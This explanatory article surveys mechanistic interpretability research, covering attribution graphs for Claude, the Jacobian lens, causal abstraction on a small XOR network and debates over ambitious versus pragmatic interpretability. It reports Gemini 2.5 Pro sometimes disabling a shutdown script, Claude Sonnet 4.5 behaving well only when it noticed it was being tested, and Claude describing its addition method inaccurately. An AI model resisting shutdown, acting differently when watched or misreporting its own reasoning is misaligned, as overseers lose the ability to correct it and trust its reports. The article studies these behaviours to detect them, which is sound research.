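Unlike a probe for "Texas", the graph gave researchers a specific chain to test, and the swap confirmed its most important part. How Claude stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is still unexplained beyond the connections between the features.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude answers "calc: 36+59=" correctly with 95. The graph splits the calculation into parallel paths, one of which tracks rough size and another the last digit:

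| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | One number is near 57 | One number ends in 9 |
| Look up the combination | About 36 plus about 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough by itself. If the rough path narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the last digit would identify it as 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. A third path of medium precision also contributes.

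The middle row is necessary because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. The feature's total is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature passes its threshold on both sums that equal 5, it must also pass it on at least one of the others, which equal 4 and 6. The same kind of algebra prevents a linear probe from separating black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

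The interventions mostly supported the two paths. When the team suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the rough path stayed mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when the team suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, Claude answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2. The experiment confirms that the paths are largely separate but doesn't fully explain the wrong answers.

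The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic. It was active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 36 + 1959. When the team replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature performs a step in addition rather than just responding to sums written with a plus sign.

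Claude adds numbers differently from the modular addition network, which used waves, though the two methods may be related. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found wave-like representations of numbers in language models and a process consistent with the Clock algorithm. Claude's last-digit path also performs addition modulo 10. But some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a wave-based description. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

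### What Claude said it had done

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the shorter prompt, with no sign of that procedure.

Claude's explanation was partly right, since the graph includes a step for adding 6 and 9. But it left out the path that estimates the sum's rough size, and it added a carried 1 that isn't in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights. The graph is incomplete, so Claude could still carry the 1 somewhere else, but the graph is much better evidence of how Claude adds than the explanation is.

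The team also found signs that Claude plans rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, adding features for a new final word made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

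### Where the traces run out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these explain only a small fraction of what Claude does.

The graphs do not show why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph links this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model found that name because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step for induction heads in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be a kind of regression here. Harder questions expose the same gap. When Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed how it produced the letter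 B but not how it recognised the correct date.

They proposed extending the method to attention scores by splitting each score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs, and the behaviour may depend on several heads. They also suggested training sparse replacements for the attention layers, as they had for the MLP blocks.

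Error terms can hide the explanation too. In one test, Claude refused a request for malware whose spelling the team had garbled. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features, which matter when Claude answers a question only because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

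Connections between features in nearby layers are better supported than chains that span many layers. When the team made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Reading a graph also takes a lot of work. A pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and no automatic method grouped the features well enough for the team's purposes. Transcoders make this harder by splitting a concept across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

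### Open tools and automated labels

Anthropic Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for circuit tracing that Anthropic has released. According to its PyPI page, the library computes an attribution graph for a model that already has transcoders, displays the graph in a browser, and lets users change features to test it. Anthropic reports using these tools to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Outsiders can now repeat the whole procedure on open models, but they can't check the results on Claude because its weights are private.

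Labelling features has changed less than the software. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. People also made mistakes: based on examples in ordinary text, the team first labelled the feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They corrected the label by plotting the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but this check isn't available for a feature about refusals.

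AI agents like those Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons could reduce the work of labelling, but researchers would still have to decide which features belong together and which paths explain the answer.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words, rather than a graph, showing what the activations at a middle layer would tend to make the model say.

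An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer. This assumes that every layer represents words in the same way, and in earlier layers it often produces nonsense. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which in this case shows how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the middle-layer stream changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, including effects on later positions as well as the current one:

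J_L = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_L

where h_L is the stream at layer L. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_L h_L))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. Gradient-based saliency maps also use slopes, but each map describes only one input. Averaging over many prompts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the model doesn't say it on a particular prompt.

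Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers replaced it with the representation of "ant".

The swap uses the lens's direction for each word. If these directions form the columns of a table V, and V† is its pseudoinverse, then

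c = V†h

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c contains the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, and c′ contains the same two amounts in reverse order. If the stream contained 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it would contain 0.2 and 3.0 after the swap, and everything unrelated to the two directions would stay the same. The researchers made this change at every token, and the model's answer became "6".

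The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that each needed one unstated step. The swap made the new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number of legs, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "ant" direction already contained some of "6".

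### Concepts without a circuit

The Jacobian lens reads representations, as a probe does, but researchers don't have to choose a property or label examples first. Its directions also affected the model's answers more than a probe's did. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unstated concept and split its direction into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens part. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on this kind of answer.

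A word can appear in the lens without affecting everything the model does. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case, so the researchers needed the swap to find out which tasks depended on it.

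The lens can also reveal the order of some steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, and separate patching experiments confirmed the order. But it did not show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 came much closer to an algorithm because it identified the paths that produced the sum. The lens finds intermediate values and, with swaps, shows that the model uses them, but it does not identify the circuit that computes them.

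Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats activations as a bag of concepts, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some lists make no sense to a person. They have not explained how concepts enter the representations that the lens reads.

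The swaps often fail. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions about each item, such as a country's capital and its language. The intended answer became the most likely in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

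### Outside views of the workspace claim

The paper's title refers to the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations found by the lens play a similar role, because the model can report them and use them for many tasks. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude does.

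Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they call the discovery a landmark. They had an interest in the result because it supported their theory, and they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing. But they identified important differences from the brain. Brain activity can sustain a thought by circulating through the same areas, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. They also said the paper had not fully demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change in the brain when a person becomes aware of something.

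Dehaene and Naccache also questioned the number of concepts the lens found. It found about 25 active at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four. They suspected that the method had inflated the number, because several words in a list may describe the same object or scene. Anthropic's later analysis grouped the words into about six coherent ideas.

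## How the three approaches compare, and what "mechanistic" has come to mean

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a model like Claude, so it is hard to use one to compare input attribution, probing and circuits research. A network with three hidden neurons makes the comparison easier:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0·h₃

Each input is either 0 or 1. The network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

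| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Three explanations of one network

At (1, 1), the gradient is 1 − 2 = −1 for each input, so lowering either input slightly would raise the output. But the function 2 − x₁ − x₂ has the same output and gradient at that point, and when both inputs are 0 it outputs 2, while the network outputs 0. We therefore can't tell from the gradient that the network computes XOR. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives both inputs a score of 0, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path and the two inputs contribute equally.

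A probe can read x₁ from h₃ with 100% accuracy, but the output depends only on the other two neurons. Those neurons have the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a probe limited to them could identify x₁ correctly on at most three of the four inputs.

Someone who reads the weights can see that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and that h₂ is 1 only when both are. Multiplying h₂ by −2 cancels the count of 2. This account correctly predicts that deleting h₃ changes nothing, and that holding h₂ at 0 changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 but leaves the other three outputs the same.

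The example favours circuits research because the network has few weights and its inputs already have names. On a large model, attribution and probing are still quick, but interpreting the weights may be impossible.

| | Input attribution | Probing | Circuits research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which parts of the input mattered to this output? | What information do the activations contain? | How do the network's parts compute the output? |
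| Access needed | Inputs and outputs, usually with gradients | Activations and labelled examples | Weights and activations, and the ability to change them |
| Main evidence | Effects of changing the input | Accuracy on new examples, compared with a control | Whether interventions have the predicted effects |
| Cost | One or more runs for each input | Collecting labels, then very little for each input | Days to months of work for each behaviour |
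| Typical error | Mistaking a local effect for a general rule | Finding information the network doesn't use | Accepting one account when others fit equally well |

Researchers often combine the three approaches. Attribution patching uses a saliency method inside a model, and the Othello researchers tested their probes by editing activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe class sparse autoencoders as probes that need no labels, and argue that, like older probes, they do not provide causal evidence. The conclusions a researcher can draw therefore depend more on the follow-up experiments than on the name of the method.

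### Two accounts of the same circuit

The weights suggest that the network computes "count minus twice AND", where AND is 1 if both inputs are on. But h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is OR, so the output is also "OR minus AND":

y = h₁ − 2h₂ = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂

Researchers test such accounts using a theory called causal abstraction. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and choose a map from the network's activations to those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

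The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace the activations that represent one variable in the first run with those from the second, and check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the two outputs match.

Suppose the first input is (1, 1), the second is (1, 0), and the variable to swap is AND, which therefore changes from 1 to 0:

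| Account | Held fixed | Activations after the swap | Prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count minus twice AND | Count = 2 | h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| OR minus AND | OR = 1 | h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both accounts pass this swap test and every other one. They predict different outputs because changing AND while keeping everything else fixed means a different change to the neurons in each account.

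In the second account, OR is a combination of two neurons. To swap such variables, researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates, here φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ − h₂, h₂). They change one coordinate and then convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one coordinate replaced)

Distributed alignment search finds a suitable φ by training. This resembles training a probe, except that success depends on the effects of interventions rather than on predicting labels.

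These two accounts are easy to reconcile, because the count is OR plus AND. A third, more troubling account splits y into the sum of h₃ − h₂, which is 1 when only x₁ is on, and h₁ − h₂ − h₃, which is 1 when only x₂ is on. This account also passes every swap that leaves h₂ unchanged. Yet it depends on h₃, which has no effect on the output, and the other two neurons have the same values whichever single input is on. The swap works because it changes h₁ as well as h₃. Makelov and colleagues found misleading patches in GPT-2 that worked in much the same way.

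### How many explanations fit?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was trained to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations.

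They also tried the opposite strategy, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. More than one algorithm achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and a single algorithm could achieve it in several places. So neither strategy identified a unique algorithm or a unique location.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so they rule out few candidate explanations. A language model's behaviour on thousands of varied prompts would presumably rule out more. But the largest circuits that researchers have explained in language models perform narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names, and researchers can't list all the rival explanations of those circuits.

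Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that the problem becomes much worse if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any network can then be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and relabelling them with whatever values the algorithm needs.

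Their experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with random weights on the name-picking task, which such models can't do. With flexible maps, the interchange accuracy still reached 100%. They also repeated earlier experiments in which a network's first layer had been the easiest to match to an algorithm, and the pattern disappeared when they used more powerful maps.

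Researchers can avoid the lookup table by allowing only linear maps, but then they may miss anything that a network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Probing researchers face the same question, and their remedies may help here too. In the name-picking experiments, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. So if an account needs a much simpler map for a trained network than for a random one, that is some evidence for the account.

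Only experiments can show how much a linear restriction would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) found no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a nonlinear form, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because all three accounts of the XOR network use linear maps.

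### Does there have to be one correct explanation?

Philosophers of science have long studied what makes an explanation mechanistic, and they often define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this work to neural networks and object to the assumption that a network has one true set of parts to be found. They criticise, among other work, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda by researchers at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which refers to "carving neural networks at their joints".

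Biologists may explain an animal's behaviour by its organs, cells or molecules, and they don't expect one of these divisions to be the only correct one. A step treated as simple at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders may not be a defect, because a coarse dictionary could suit some purposes and a fine dictionary others.

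Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a network's own computation is an implicit explanation of its output, which gives researchers something definite to extract. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation only to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its steps to match the activations at each layer. "Count minus twice AND" does well on explanatory faithfulness, since the count and AND are the values of h₁ and h₂.

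These views are closer than they first appear. Someone can accept several good accounts of the XOR network and still reject the one that depends on h₃, because it includes a distinction that makes no difference to the output. How much detail an account needs can depend on its purpose, but its causal claims must still be true. Researchers have not yet agreed on a test that excludes false causal claims without also excluding useful redescriptions.

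Williams and colleagues also clear up an ambiguity in the word "feature". Researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. They also usually count something as a representation only if it helps drive behaviour, so h₃ carries information about x₁ but does not represent it in this sense.

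### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers used "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

| Sense | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal activations |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the community that grew up around the circuits programme |
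| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI models, especially language models |

The probe on h₃ is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense. In the narrow cultural sense, whether it counts depends on who trained the probe. Some researchers want a stricter technical definition that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Under that definition, an account of induction heads would not qualify unless it also explained how the model recognises a repeated pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

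The cultural senses of "mechanistic" exist because two groups of researchers studied language models separately. The older group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had an interpretability track.

The newer group began to form in 2021, when the circuits researchers turned from images to language. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, and worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed, and people who joined the newer group often read nothing published before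 2021.

When the two groups began to meet at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their results. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov said that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. In his popular guide to the field, for example, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it in 2020. He also classed activation patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic, which shows how hard it had become to draw a technical boundary.

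The charge of rediscovery is fair for probing and patching, but much weaker for accounts that researchers derived from the weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the circuits programme was new in research on image models, where it began. They also credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described heads one at a time. The circuits researchers had a different long-term aim, too. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented his team's research as a foundation, with superposition as the first obstacle and large models as a later challenge.

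NLP researchers soon began to use the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe give mostly practical reasons: students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, charities concerned about AI risk had given millions in grants for it, and using the term showed that a researcher was taking part in the conversation. They credit the newer group with making interpretability popular and hope the two groups will work together.

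"Mechanistic interpretability" originally meant trying to understand networks fully, but the term now also covers work that merely uses a model's internals. To distinguish the two, Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the original goal "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". Researchers disagree about whether that goal is worth pursuing.

### The case for full understanding

Gao defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each one reveals only a little, so the programmer can easily misunderstand the program. A debugger, which displays the program's state as it runs, can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Similarly, two models might behave equally well, one because it is well-intentioned and the other because it is scheming, but differ internally.

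He also argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Understanding the reason gives them a better chance of predicting which changes to a model will break it.

Gao also argues that full understanding is a clear enough goal to guide research. One test he suggests is to write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace its real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the XOR network uses only the count, giving it the activations from (1, 0) when the input is (0, 1) shouldn't change the output, and it doesn't. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones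 for now.

As evidence of progress, Gao points out that the name-picking circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, while circuits from his team's weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is harder because his team trained new models to be readable, whereas the name-picking circuit came from an existing model. His next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

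One commenter on the post argued that the goal is probably unattainable because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small make this difficult in practice as well as in theory. The commenter also saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for explanations that are merely more reliable than the alternatives.

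Another commenter replied that ambitious methods may eventually achieve more. If developers use a simple internal signal to detect bad behaviour and then train against it, the model may learn to behave badly without producing the signal. A deeper understanding might help them find and correct the cause instead. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on ambitious methods, but it doesn't show that they can succeed.

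Some 2026 results are encouraging for Gao's side. Researchers explained many individual weights in sparse models and split the weights of a small ordinary model into simpler parts. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have coherent meanings, superposition may also be less of an obstacle than researchers had thought.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had also given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

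The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with a "proxy task", a test on current models that stands in for the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including ordinary prompting, and uses more complex ones only if those fail.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at noticing that it was being tested, and behaved well because of it. Anthropic's researchers found a direction v associated with this awareness by comparing the model's activations on just two contrasting prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it:

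x ← x − αv

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared. The post acknowledges that pushing a model's activations in any direction can have side effects, so researchers must check that the extra misbehaviour is what the model would do outside a test.

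In another case, the team needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers undervalue behavioural experiments as a way to form and test ideas about mechanisms.

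One worry is that this approach will miss breakthroughs. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team accepts that this objection may be right and reports that its members disagree. It still thinks too many researchers do curiosity-driven work, because that is the work they enjoy most.

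*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises judging research on a model's internals by the same practical results as research on its behaviour. It argues that research on internals takes more resources, so only projects that beat behavioural methods will survive, and these may not be the ones that produce the most understanding. Its example is methods that translate activations into written explanations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the explanation can describe thoughts the model never had.

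The DeepMind team's best answer is that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to discover it. But a task that rewards finding a planted goal may not reward the slow work of explaining a mechanism with no immediate use, such as the one a model uses for modular addition.

### The case against starting from the parts

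The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Hiscott reject the circuits approach more completely in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems whose overall behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. In their view, AI researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model through its neurons, just as meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking individual molecules.

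Their best argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fit in a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. If the explanation leaves out unusual cases, it misses the ones where safety failures are most likely.

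The modular addition network shows that this argument doesn't always hold. A few lines of trigonometry explain most of what its 512 neurons do on every possible input. But language models store a huge number of separate facts, and no short rule will generate the names of the London boroughs. Researchers might therefore explain how a model looks up and combines facts without being able to summarise all the facts it stores.

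They may not be able to do even that. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that researchers merely assume there are processes simple enough for people to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this is a conjecture. They call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the principle is false.

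Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent". Besides saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months finding components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Chris Potts answers this kind of criticism in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a rival design to the transformer, and an early attribution method with helping to produce a leading image classifier in 2013. His examples refute the claim that interpretability has had no practical benefits, but only some come from circuits research.

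Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. The method used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a form of representation engineering, so that result supports their case. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that a mechanistic approach doesn't have to treat the lowest as the most important. Their reply addresses the complaint about reductionism but not the one about compression. It also makes the disagreement partly about the word "mechanistic", since representation engineering counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense.

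In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a more literal version of the weather analogy: a theory of training that they call learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would predict overall quantities, such as a model's performance, without following every component. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. A theory of training might eventually explain why networks that learn modular addition settle on a few frequencies, but finding out which neurons in a particular network use which frequency would still require looking inside it.
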